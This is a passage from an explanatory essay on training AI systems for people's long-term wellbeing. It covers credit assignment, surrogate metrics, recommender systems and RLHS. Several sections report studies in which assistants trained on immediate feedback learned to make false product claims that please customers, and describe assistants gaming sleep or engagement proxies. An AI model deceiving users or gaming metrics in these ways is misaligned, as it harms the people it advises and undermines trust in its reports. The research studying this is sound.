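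Mistaking a related quantity for reward isn't always this harmful. If people choose by regret and engineers assume partial return, the model learns the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. Treating the exact advantage as reward always preserves the best policy. In the three-state example, the advantage of moving on from the instrumental goal is 0 and that of staying is about −1.19, so a system that treated these as rewards would correctly move on. But systems trained on an approximately learned advantage did poorly in a set of test environments, according to Marklund and colleagues. So it matters a good deal which theory of choice is true of people, and the human evidence so far comes mostly from simple games.

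### Inferring values from other values

Representing the link between means and ends can also help a system. People care about far more things than they ever get to choose between, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls the value generalisation problem. In the paper's example, de Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. He is equally sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because a scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone cares about, such as health.

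His claim is that human values bear rational relations to one another. Many of the things a person values, she values because she believes that they lead to others, so a system can infer new values from known ones. In his notation the total value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself. The impact on x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't, using the person's own beliefs about what causes what.

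His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that catching flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. If the sore arm is worth −0.3 to her, the vaccination is worth 1.2 overall. An ordinary reward model fitted to her choice would only give vaccination a positive score. With the structure, a system can predict, without observing another choice, that she would prefer a nasal spray with the same protection and no sore arm, at 1.5. It can also predict that she wouldn't get vaccinated if she learned that she was already immune, because only the sore arm would be left.

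By the same reasoning, the midnight assistant might not need ratings of every possible reply. If it knew that the woman cares about being patient with her children and believes tiredness makes her short with them, it could infer that she values sleep and would want some replies she has never seen. De Font-Reaulx argues that this extends even to catastrophes that have never happened, since nobody needs to live through one to show they would hate it.

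This proposal is not yet tested, and it probably helps more with means than with ends. Knowing why Miriam wants a vaccination doesn't reveal whether she likes opera. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, but his argument leaves open how many basic values there are and how much they vary between people. The proposal also depends on knowing what a person believes. A man who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A system needs other evidence to tell which, such as knowing that he hates anchovies. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the rational structure is itself a normative assumption. It is attractive because people seem to rely on it constantly when they interpret each other, but it will mislead a system wherever someone's values lack this structure.

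Suppose a system manages to separate what a person wants from what they believe, and finds that the belief is false. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because he thinks it barely harms his health. The system could help him get cigarettes, as he wishes, or act on what he would want if he knew the risk. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which it should do.

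## Assigning credit for outcomes that arrive weeks later

Even with a perfect reward model, the midnight assistant would have to find out which of its replies kept the woman awake. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace this problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who noted in 1961 that every final success depends on a vast number of earlier decisions. They explain that the problem is hard when a result comes long after the action, when actions seldom affect the result, and when many different routes lead to the same result, all of which apply to the woman's three weeks of bad sleep.

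### How much a later day counts

The designer first has to decide how much late results matter, by choosing the discount factor γ. Suppose a warm reply is worth +1 at once and, because it starts a habit of late nights, costs 0.1 a day for the next 60 days. Its total is

G = 1 − 0.1 × (γ + γ² + … + γ⁶⁰)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the total is −5. At γ = 0.9 a day, the sum in brackets is 8.98 and the total is about +0.10, so training makes the reply more frequent. At γ = 0.99, the sum is 44.8 and the total is about −3.5, so training makes it less frequent. The total changes sign at roughly γ = 0.91. More data about the woman won't settle which γ is right, because γ expresses how much day 60 should count compared with today. Day 60 counts 0.2% as much as today at γ = 0.9 and 55% as much at γ = 0.99.

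The discount applies to each step, which need not be a day. If the assistant sends 50 replies a day and its engineers set γ to 0.99 per reply, each day of delay multiplies the value of a result by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The warm reply is then worth about +0.85. For a discount of 0.99 per day, the engineers would need to set γ to about 0.9998 per reply.

One drawback of a γ close to 1 is that each extra day that counts adds its own luck to the total. If the luck of each day is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, the discounted luck of 60 days has a standard deviation of 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 5.9 at γ = 0.99. Judging a reply whose effects are all immediate therefore takes about eight times as many examples at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9 for the same accuracy. A high γ also strengthens any incentive to change people for the sake of later rewards, as Hibbard's first design showed.

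### Passing the result back a step at a time

The standard method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988. It uses prediction errors to correct predictions step by step, as in the example of the commuter's drive home. It needs only a record of situations, actions and rewards in the order they happened.

A late result is slow to change the estimates for earlier states. For example, suppose the states "midnight", "awake at two" and "breakfast" occur in that order on each of three nights, followed by a report worth −10. All estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.1 and there is no discounting.

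| After night | Midnight | Awake at two | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −0.28 | −2.71 |

The midnight estimate first changes on the third night, by only a thousandth of the reported value. With 60 steps between the reply and the report, the estimate would first change on the sixtieth repetition and take about 600 repetitions to get halfway to −10. At one step a day, 600 repetitions would take one person 98 years, though they could be spread across many users.

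In this simple chain, the number of repetitions grows in proportion to the delay. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) reports a proof that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its error can grow exponentially with the delay.

An alternative, Monte Carlo learning, is to wait for the report and then adjust every earlier estimate directly. This moves the midnight estimate to −1 on the first night. But the report also reflects everything else that happened in the meantime. If each day adds the same amount of independent random variation, the number of examples needed to detect an effect of a given size rises in proportion to the number of days.

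Eligibility traces, which go back to work by A. Harry Klopf in 1972, are a compromise. Each state has a trace that is set to 1 when the system visits that state and is multiplied by γλ at each later step, where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. The system applies each prediction error to all recent states in proportion to their traces. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the report of −10 lowers the breakfast estimate by 1, the two o'clock estimate by 0.9 and the midnight estimate by 0.81, all on the first night.

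Traces need no more data than TD learning does, but they assign credit by recency. If the assistant gave a weather forecast just before the report, the forecast gets more blame than the midnight reply. A reply 60 steps back gets 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, of the blame that the latest step gets. Raising λ to 0.99 increases this to 55%, but then every recipe and forecast in the last 60 steps gets at least as much. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) calls this way of sharing out credit naive. It is sensible when causes usually come just before their effects, as they do in many games, but it is a bad guess for sleep debt.

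### Dividing up the final result

Arjona-Medina and colleagues deal with the delay by moving the reward to earlier steps. Their method, RUDDER, trains a neural network with a memory on completed episodes. At each step, the network predicts the final result from what has happened so far, and the change in that prediction becomes the step's reward. Here is how this might work for a month that ends with a report of −6.

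| Event | Predicted result | Reward for the event |
|---|---|---|
| Month begins | 0 | |
| A deadline moves forward | −1 | −1 |
| The assistant replies warmly at midnight | −3 | −2 |
| The assistant gives a weather forecast | −3 | 0 |
| A child falls ill | −6 | −3 |
| The assistant suggests a soup | −6 | 0 |

The rewards add up to −6, the same as the report. If the network's last prediction misses the true result, a correction at the end makes up the difference. Every sequence keeps the same total, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A poor division of the reward slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best. With an ideal division, the expected future reward is always zero, so the system can judge the warm reply by averaging the rewards that arrive with it, instead of waiting a month each time.

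Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a person who repairs pocket watches and wants to know which brands are worth repairing. Delivery costs depend on the brand, because of packing, and on the weather. A network trained on enough deliveries can recognise bad weather and attribute the extra cost to it, which leaves a less noisy estimate for each brand. The sick child in the table corresponds to the weather in this example.

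This depends on the record containing the child's illness. If nobody told the assistant about it, the network can only attribute the −3 to something else or leave it in the final correction. A prediction can also fall because of what an event reveals. If the people who open the assistant at midnight already sleep badly, the prediction drops when the conversation starts, whatever the assistant replies. To judge the reply's effect correctly, the system has to compare different replies to people in the same state.

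In one of the test games, a player makes 20 moves on a grid. Going up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 immediately. Later moves don't affect the score. Choosing the right opening is like accepting a less pleasant evening for a better month. RUDDER learned it far faster than methods that used eligibility traces or added hints to the reward. The results were less dramatic on 52 Atari video games, where adding RUDDER to a standard learning algorithm gave a higher final average score in 29 games and a lower one in 23. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*.

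The method needs many completed episodes, each with a measured result. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses a version of RUDDER on a toy task that can be fully described by eight numbers, and even there the network starts training only after more than 256 episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their network has trouble with very long sequences and that dividing up the reward may introduce spurious signals. For the Atari games, they cut each sequence into chunks of 500 frames, which is much shorter than a month of conversation.

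### Reasoning back from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turn the usual question round. Instead of asking what will follow from an action, they ask how likely it is, given what followed, that the system had taken that action. As *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) sets out, the method weights later rewards by the ratio

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

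Here π is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and h is the probability that it took a, given the outcome observed later.

Suppose the assistant replies warmly to half of the people who ask whether they should go to bed and says goodnight to the other half. A fifth of all these people then have a month of bad sleep, and 60% of the bad sleepers had received the warm reply. Dividing each reply's share among the bad sleepers by its share among everyone gives a ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the warm reply and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the goodnight. Bad months therefore follow 24% of warm replies and 16% of goodnights. A weather forecast that has nothing to do with sleep has a ratio of 1, so it gets no credit or blame, however recently the assistant gave it.

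The method turns credit assignment into ordinary supervised learning, according to *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021). Engineers collect triples of an earlier state, an action and a later state, and train a model to predict the probability of each action from the two states. Alipov and colleagues list learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question.

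The longer the delay, the more the outcome depends on other things, so the ratio for any one reply moves towards 1. If the ratio were 1.01 instead of 1.2, the warm reply would precede 50.5% of bad months, and a company would need records of about 78,000 bad months to distinguish this reliably from 50%. The company would also have to know why the assistant chose each reply. If the assistant tends to be warm with people who sound unhappy, and unhappy people sleep badly, the ratio will exceed 1 even for a harmless reply, unless the state s records how unhappy they sounded. Choosing between the replies at random avoids this problem.

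Pignatelli and colleagues describe a later refinement that separates an action's contribution from luck. The system identifies later events that the reply didn't affect, such as whether the child fell ill, and compares the outcome with those of other cases where these events went the same way. This reduces the noise considerably if the system can observe those events.

### Simulating both replies

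With a world model, the system can start from the conversation at midnight and simulate the 60 days after the warm reply and the 60 days after the goodnight. It repeats this many times and compares the averages. Each simulated future is called a rollout. The illness, the deadline and the coffee can be identical in both versions, so they don't affect the difference between the averages. This is never the case with records of real people. Hibbard relied on this kind of simulation to connect a late reply with a bad mood at breakfast.

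To build the model, engineers need records of how one day leads to the next, including sleep and mood. They don't necessarily need to follow people for the full 60 days, because the model can join short stretches together. That makes rollouts attractive when late outcomes are scarce, but errors can compound. If the model overestimates by 2% how much of one day's tiredness carries over into the next, after 60 days it will overstate the carried-over tiredness by a factor of 1.02⁶⁰, or about 3.3. Such errors fade if people recover quickly from a bad night, but whether they do is one of the things the model has to get right.

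Delay remains a problem even with a perfect simulator, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. In one of the games in *RUDDER*, an agent walks to a bomb and defuses it, losing a little reward with each step towards it, and learns only at the end whether this was worthwhile. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible moves. The search fell further behind as the delay grew, apparently at an exponential rate.

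### When a person supplies the foresight

Another approach avoids most of the delay by having a person judge each action as it happens. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns from a trainer who watches the system and presses a button to approve or disapprove. The system may take several more actions before the trainer reacts. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains that TAMER therefore estimates how long people take to respond and divides the credit among recent actions according to the probability that the trainer meant each one.

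*Deep TAMER* (2017), a version that uses neural networks, tried two such estimates. In one, every delay between 0.28 and 4 seconds is equally likely, so an action two seconds before the button press can get credit but one five seconds before cannot. In the other, the average delay is 0.56 seconds. The system learned to play *Bowling*, a game whose late rewards give ordinary methods trouble. It outperformed its human trainers after 7 minutes of training and an expert player after 15. The ordinary methods in the comparison had not learned a successful policy after 50 to 100 million steps.

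According to *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018), a trainer has a model of an action's long-term effects, so her immediate judgement already includes them. A spectator at a bowling alley, for example, can tell early on whether the ball will hit the pins. This foresight lets a person assign credit within seconds. A tired user can give a thumbs-up at midnight just as quickly, but she is much worse at foreseeing her month than the spectator is at foreseeing where the ball will go. TAMER's method of spreading credit over the last few seconds can't correct for her poor foresight.

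### Why a life is harder than a game

Unlike a game of *Bowling*, which an algorithm can play thousands of times from the same starting position, the woman's month happens only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone if the assistant had said goodnight. A company can compare her with other people, but they have different jobs, children and reasons to be awake. Her wellbeing also isn't recorded automatically, as a game's score is. Unless someone asks her how she has slept, or she agrees to wear a device that records it, there is no later outcome to assign credit for.

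People also adapt. After two months of short nights, she may be used to being tired and report the same satisfaction as before. Or the harm may have faded because she now goes to bed earlier. The company can't tell these apart with a single question about satisfaction, and in both cases the measured effect shrinks while the company waits.

A randomised trial deals with the other causes, because on average they affect both groups equally. It needs a lot of people, however, if the effect is small. Suppose a company gives one group the present assistant and another group a version that encourages people to go to bed, then measures life satisfaction in both. Let d be the difference between the groups, in standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is

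n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. For d = 0.02,

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.0004 = 39,200

or about 40,000 people per group. If only a fifth of participants answer the final survey, the company has to enrol nearly 200,000 per group, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Halving the effect quadruples the numbers. An effect of 0.08 in the first week needs only about 2,450 people per group, but if it has shrunk to 0.02 by the time that matters, the trial needs sixteen times as many.

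An effect of 0.02 standard deviations can matter when it reaches many people. If answers on the ladder from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 steps, the effect is 0.04 of a step per person. Across 100 million users, that adds up to 4 million steps, as much as moving 4 million people up by one step.

The trial also measures only the effect of the assistant's general way of replying, not the effect of each reply. If 300 replies a month contribute equally to the effect of 0.02, measuring one of them separately would take 300² times as many people, or about 3.5 billion per group. So it is probably more practical to assign credit to the system's habits, such as what it does whenever a tired person asks whether to stay, and engineers will have to decide which habits to test.

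Researchers can sometimes use old records instead of running a new trial. In off-policy evaluation, they give more weight to logged cases in which the old assistant did what the new one would do. This works for single replies but becomes impractical over long sequences, because too few records match. If the old assistant chose between two replies by tossing a coin each turn, half of its conversations would match the new assistant's choices for one turn, but only about one in a million would match for 20 turns in a row.

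In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) evaluated each turn of an AI health coach separately and didn't claim to estimate long-term value without bias. Seven students had 350 turns of conversation with the coach and rated 280 of them. A policy of always using tools, such as web search or data analysis, had the best average score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using them. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using tools lowered estimated satisfaction by about 1.4 standard deviations. This is only weak evidence, because the seven students were spread over four types of user. The trial showed how an average can hide harm to some users, but it measured ratings and successful tool calls, not whether anyone's health improved.

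### Early measurements in place of late ones

Waiting a year for every result would make development very slow, so companies look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several surrogates into a surrogate index. Researchers use older data, which include both the early measurements and the late outcome for each person, to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measurements. A new trial then has to collect only the early measurements. The researchers apply the formula to the trial's treatment and control groups and compare the average predictions.

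Suppose older data show that each extra hour of sleep a night predicts a position 0.3 steps higher on the ladder a year later, and each extra meeting with friends a week predicts one 0.2 steps higher. In a two-week trial, a new version of the assistant adds 0.2 hours of sleep a night and removes 0.1 meetings a week. The estimated effect after a year is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = +0.04 steps.

This is valid only if the assistant affects later satisfaction entirely through what the index measures, and if the formula from the older data still holds for the people in the trial. Suppose the new version also makes people less confident in their own decisions, which lowers their satisfaction a year later by 0.1. The true effect is then −0.06, while the index still gives +0.04. No analysis of the two-week data would reveal this. Adding more measurements makes the index less likely to miss an effect,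 but someone has to think of the right ones. A correlation between sleep and satisfaction isn't enough either, because it might arise only because people with easy lives have more of both.

Optimisation makes these conditions harder to meet. An index may work well for the versions of an assistant that a company has already tried, but fail for those that training produces. Suppose the phone records sleep as time without use. An assistant might learn to tell people to leave their phones in the kitchen at ten, after which they watch television until two. Recorded sleep rises by an hour and the index by 0.3 steps, but real sleep doesn't change. An ordinary trial of a sensible new version would never have revealed this problem, but a system that searches for whatever raises the index will select this advice over a real improvement of 0.04 steps.

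A company can reduce the danger by following some people for the full year under each new version and refitting the formula. It would have to wait a year again, but only for this check. It would also have to reserve the late outcomes for checking and avoid repeatedly using the same results to choose new versions.

### What recommenders optimise in 2026

Recommender systems on large platforms are the best place to see such methods in use, because their operators can run trials on millions of people. Several of these systems now optimize for outcomes beyond the next click.

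*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) looks for early behaviour that predicts whether users of Pinterest, a site for browsing and saving images, keep coming back. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two. Given a random pair of users, one from that 4% and one from the rest, a model trained on one day's behaviour could pick out the returning user about 65 to 70% of the time.

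Some signals changed direction when the team accounted for how much each person had seen. Browsing many topics lightly seemed at first to predict return, but it predicted the opposite once the team measured behaviour per image and compared it with each person's usual level. Saving images still predicted return, as did following long chains of related images, which the team calls a "rabbit hole". Longer sessions also went with quicker returns. The team notes that this evidence is observational, so it doesn't show that lengthening someone's session would bring them back.

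The team then rewarded the recommender for what users did later in a session, giving less weight to later steps, and penalised it for images that people opened and left almost at once. In tests of three to four weeks, rewarding recommendations that led to later downloads and screenshots increased "successful sessions" by 0.36%. A session counts as successful if the user does something such as saving, searching or opening an image.

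At first, the penalty applied to any image that a user closed within a second, and the overall figures for the home page improved. But longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. Closing an image after, say, 0.7 seconds didn't mean the same thing for them as it did for regular users. The team lowered the threshold for these users to half a second, and in a month-long test the trends were positive for both groups. The original surrogate had worked on average but failed for some users, and the company found out only because it kept measuring.

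Netflix trains a ranker built on a large language model to take long-term outcomes into account. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) describe separate reward models that estimate how strongly each kind of viewing is associated with later outcomes, such as members returning, exploring more of the catalogue or staying engaged. These estimates become weights in training, so a mistake about a play with a weight of 2 counts four times as much as the same mistake about a play with a weight of 0.5. The team preferred this to full reinforcement learning, which had shown additional gains in early experiments but was expensive to train.

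In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec improved the company's core online metric by 0.006% compared with the existing ranker, a statistically significant result. The test compared two entire systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the long-term weights.

YouTube's engineers have started to automate the choice of reward. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that signals of true satisfaction are noisy and sparse and take days or weeks to arrive, so their ranking model learns from a proxy built from behaviour within a session. Language-model agents propose new versions of that proxy, check them against old data, and send the promising ones to live tests, where they are evaluated on slower business metrics. One agent added a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with the site, which raised the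 main site-wide metric by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.08%). The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. This speeds up the search for good proxies, but also for proxies that exploit flaws in the business metrics. If 100 changes with no effect all went to live tests, two or three would probably look like significant improvements by chance.

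These companies often describe their aim as satisfaction, and so does some academic work. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) tested their recommender, LERL, on simulated users. The table shows what they counted in each of the four tests.

| Work | Stated aim | What the test counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
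| Wang and colleagues, Pinterest | Long-term engagement and retention | Successful sessions, time spent, active users | Successful sessions +0.36% |
| Li and colleagues, Netflix | Long-term member satisfaction | Short-term and long-term online metrics | Core metric +0.006% |
| Wang and colleagues, YouTube | Long-term user satisfaction | Business metrics for the site and for one part of it | Site-wide metric +0.05% |
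| Xia and colleagues | Long-term user satisfaction | Session length and total clicks, in simulation | 17.2 interactions per session, against 14.4 for the next longest |

In the simulation, "long-term" meant at most 20 interactions in one session. Simulated users left sooner if the system kept showing them the same category of video, so a recommender that varied the categories would almost automatically keep them longer. LERL did this, and on one dataset its users clicked 12.3 times per session, compared with 9.8 for the best rival. But clicks per interaction were nearly identical (0.719 and 0.720), so the extra clicks came from longer sessions, and nothing suggests that users liked each recommendation more.

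Retention is better evidence of satisfaction than a click, since people tend to abandon services that disappoint them for long enough. But by this measure, the woman at midnight would be a success. She stays for two hours, does more the longer she stays, and is back the next night, which counts as a deep session and a quick return on Pinterest's measures.

Small effects are hard to detect elsewhere because studies have too few people, but these companies have enough. Netflix has hundreds of millions of members, so a tenth of its traffic probably involves tens of millions of people. A survey of life satisfaction or sleep with 40,000 respondents per group would need only a small fraction of them. The company would have to wait longer than four weeks and persuade people to answer, and some members might reasonably object to a film service asking about their sleep. But at this scale, the company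 can't dismiss calls to train systems for long-term wellbeing by claiming that the effects are too small to measure.

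## Asking for feedback after the outcome is known

Large trials can measure how an assistant's general way of replying affects people over months, but training also needs judgements of individual replies. Users can judge a reply in seconds, but they then have to guess how things will turn out. Someone who rates a shopping recommendation before the parcel arrives is partly predicting whether she will be happy with the purchase. An assistant can raise her rating by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic, and making her more optimistic is often easier.

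*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove the reward for false optimism. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a judgement. Hindsight credit assignment also works backward from outcomes, but it divides up a reward that has already arrived, whereas RLHS changes the judgement that the reward is based on.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

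Suppose a conversation ends at step k, and the person then acts on it, for instance by buying a television. The hindsight value of what follows is the discounted reward she actually gets:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

The sum runs from t = k to t = k + N, where N is how far ahead anyone looks. The state of the world is sₜ, her action is aₜ, and θ stands for her preferences. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a judge has to average over possible futures. Let EU(s, z) be that average if the world is in state s and the person leaves the conversation in state of mind z, which includes her beliefs and her mood. Two averages then matter:

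- foresight value = the average of EU(s, z) when s follows her own beliefs, b(s | z)
- expected hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z) when s follows the simulator's beliefs, P(s | w)

Here w is the information the simulator has. Her state of mind z appears in both values because her beliefs affect what she buys. In the foresight value, z also affects how good she expects the purchase to be, which gives the assistant a reason to mislead her.

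In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer insisted on a television with 8K resolution, but the shop's three sets, priced at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816, were all 4K. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told her that the two cheaper sets had 8K, and she bought the cheapest. An assistant trained with hindsight told her that none of them did, and she bought nothing.

Liang and colleagues score a purchase as 1 if the item has the required feature and −1 if it doesn't, and score buying nothing as 0. Suppose the customer is 90% sure that the false reply is true and compares the two replies using the logistic formula that reward models use.

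| | False reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | Buys the $1,021 set | Buys nothing |
| Foresight value | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance that she prefers this reply at once | 69% | 31% |
| Hindsight value | −1 | 0 |
| Chance that she prefers it after the outcome | 27% | 73% |

Training on the customer's immediate choices makes the false reply more frequent, and training on her later ones makes it less frequent. Her preferences and purchase are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether she knows the set's resolution when she judges the assistant.

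### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It questioned the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop that had served it better. The customer could not see each item's eight features but could sometimes see its price. For each assistant, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They then tested the trained assistants on 1,200 further scenarios.

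Some customers also wanted a low price. Their utility for a suitable item was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price they paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K set when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 has a utility of 0.77.

In the immediate condition, the customer judged the service before learning anything about the purchase. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement. With "oracle hindsight", it received all the information. The researchers trained the assistant with two methods, PPO and DPO. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly produces new replies and scores them with a reward model. DPO adjusts the assistant directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model.

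Training Llama-2-7B with PPO on immediate feedback raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered true utility to −0.71. If every customer had bought something and none had cared about price, only about one purchase in seven would have met the customer's requirement. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing. Partial hindsight kept satisfaction high and raised utility to 0.18. DPO on immediate feedback produced a smaller gap between satisfaction and utility than PPO did. This fits Meta's work on AI characters, where choosing among existing replies seemed safer than using reinforcement learning to search for high scores.

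A simulated customer may not behave like a real one, so the researchers gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. That is good agreement, but a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed, and shopping for a television with one fixed requirement leaves little room for personal taste.

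They then tested the assistants, which were Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, with a requirement the researchers had set, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought an item then found out whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

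| Training | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column may be the most worrying for a company. Before people knew the outcome, they rated the worse assistant slightly higher than the better one. An A/B test of immediate ratings would have given the company no reason to reject the worse assistant.

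The p-values for the differences in later ratings and utility are about 4 in 100 million, but they probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Participants received replies that the assistants had generated in advance, so the study compares the two assistants on only ten scenarios. The assistant trained on immediate feedback made false claims in eight of them, and the other assistant made none. The study shows convincingly that people resent such claims once they discover them, but it gives a much less precise estimate of how often each kind of training produces them.

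### What the assistants learned

Training for satisfaction could have made the assistant worse at working out which televisions have 8K, or it could have changed only what the assistant told customers. In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested which had happened, using the models they had already trained. They took the cheapest item in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied whether the product information given to the assistant confirmed that the item had the feature the customer wanted, ruled it out or left it unspecified. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature.

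| Product information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test, so a customer who heard "yes" before the training could be 73% confident that the product information confirmed the feature. After the training, she could be only 39% confident, barely above the 33% she could have assumed without asking.

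The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it, as a multiple-choice question, whether an item had the feature and measuring the probability it gave each answer. These beliefs changed much less than its claims did. The model could still largely tell which items had the feature, but its replies to customers depended much less on that knowledge. This supports the explanation in *RLHS*, because an assistant that gains by raising a customer's forecast can do so without becoming confused itself. But the follow-up used the same models and the same kind of shop, so it isn't an independent replication.

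The effects also extended beyond shopping, the only subject the assistants had trained on. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from language models, the assistants trained with hindsight did better than the original models, and those trained on immediate feedback did worse. In the July 2026 version of *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues added restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and tested the models on two more benchmarks, HaluEval, which covers invented facts, and TrustLLM, which covers trustworthiness. Hindsight training again outperformed the alternatives. Honesty in one setting seems to carry over to others, at least when the test is factual accuracy, but none of these benchmarks measures whether advice improves people's lives.

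Partial hindsight also left some bad advice undetected. In one of the examples in *RLHS*, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the product information lists one at $950 and another at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that the $950 model was the only suitable one, and she bought it. The racks did adjust, so she would have been satisfied, but her score was only 770/950 = 0.81. She never learned about the cheaper model, so her later rating couldn't penalise the assistant for leaving it out. In the human study, customers who bought nothing also learned nothing further, so their ratings couldn't penalise an assistant for wrongly talking them out of a good purchase.

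Oracle hindsight would close this gap in a shop, where a full list of products exists. It is much harder to provide elsewhere. For example, a woman who takes a job on an assistant's advice learns how that job turns out, but nobody can tell her how the one she turned down would have gone.

### When a wrong simulator does harm

An RLHS simulator has no privileged information about real outcomes, so it will sometimes be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than one might expect, because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says and the assistant therefore gains nothing by trying to influence them. For example, an assistant might talk a customer into believing that a television has 8K, but this wouldn't affect the simulated outcome because the simulator never sees the conversation.

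This is a good argument against manipulation, but it doesn't rule out errors that are in the simulator from the start. Suppose 60% of televisions with an unspecified resolution have 8K in the simulation, but only 10% do in reality. Recommending one is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the simulation and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 in reality. The honest alternative, advising against a purchase, is worth 0 in both. Training will therefore favour the bad recommendation, even though the assistant can't influence the 60% figure. An error steers training towards the replies it favours, but it is harmless if it shifts the scores of all replies equally, because it cancels out when they are compared.

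The problem can grow during training, because the assistant starts to give replies unlike those on which the simulator was tested. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from another field. In that study, one model proposed ways to improve language models and a second predicted how well each proposal would work. The researchers carried out proposals at several points in training and compared the results with the predictions. Early in training, a fixed predictor was about as reliable as one that they kept updating, but it became less reliable as the proposing model changed. The same may well happen with advice, in which case a company would need a steady supply of real outcomes to update its simulator.

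Hiding the conversation from the simulator is also harder outside a shop. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what anyone says about it, so the simulator doesn't need the transcript. At midnight, the assistant's reply affects how lonely the woman feels, whether she lies awake thinking about it, and whether she opens the assistant again the next night. A simulator that can't read the reply will miss most of these effects, but one that can may be swayed by it, for instance if the assistant adds that people sleep better after a good conversation. Even in the shopping experiments, the simulated customer saw the conversations again when it compared the two shops, so it could still have given some credit for charm.

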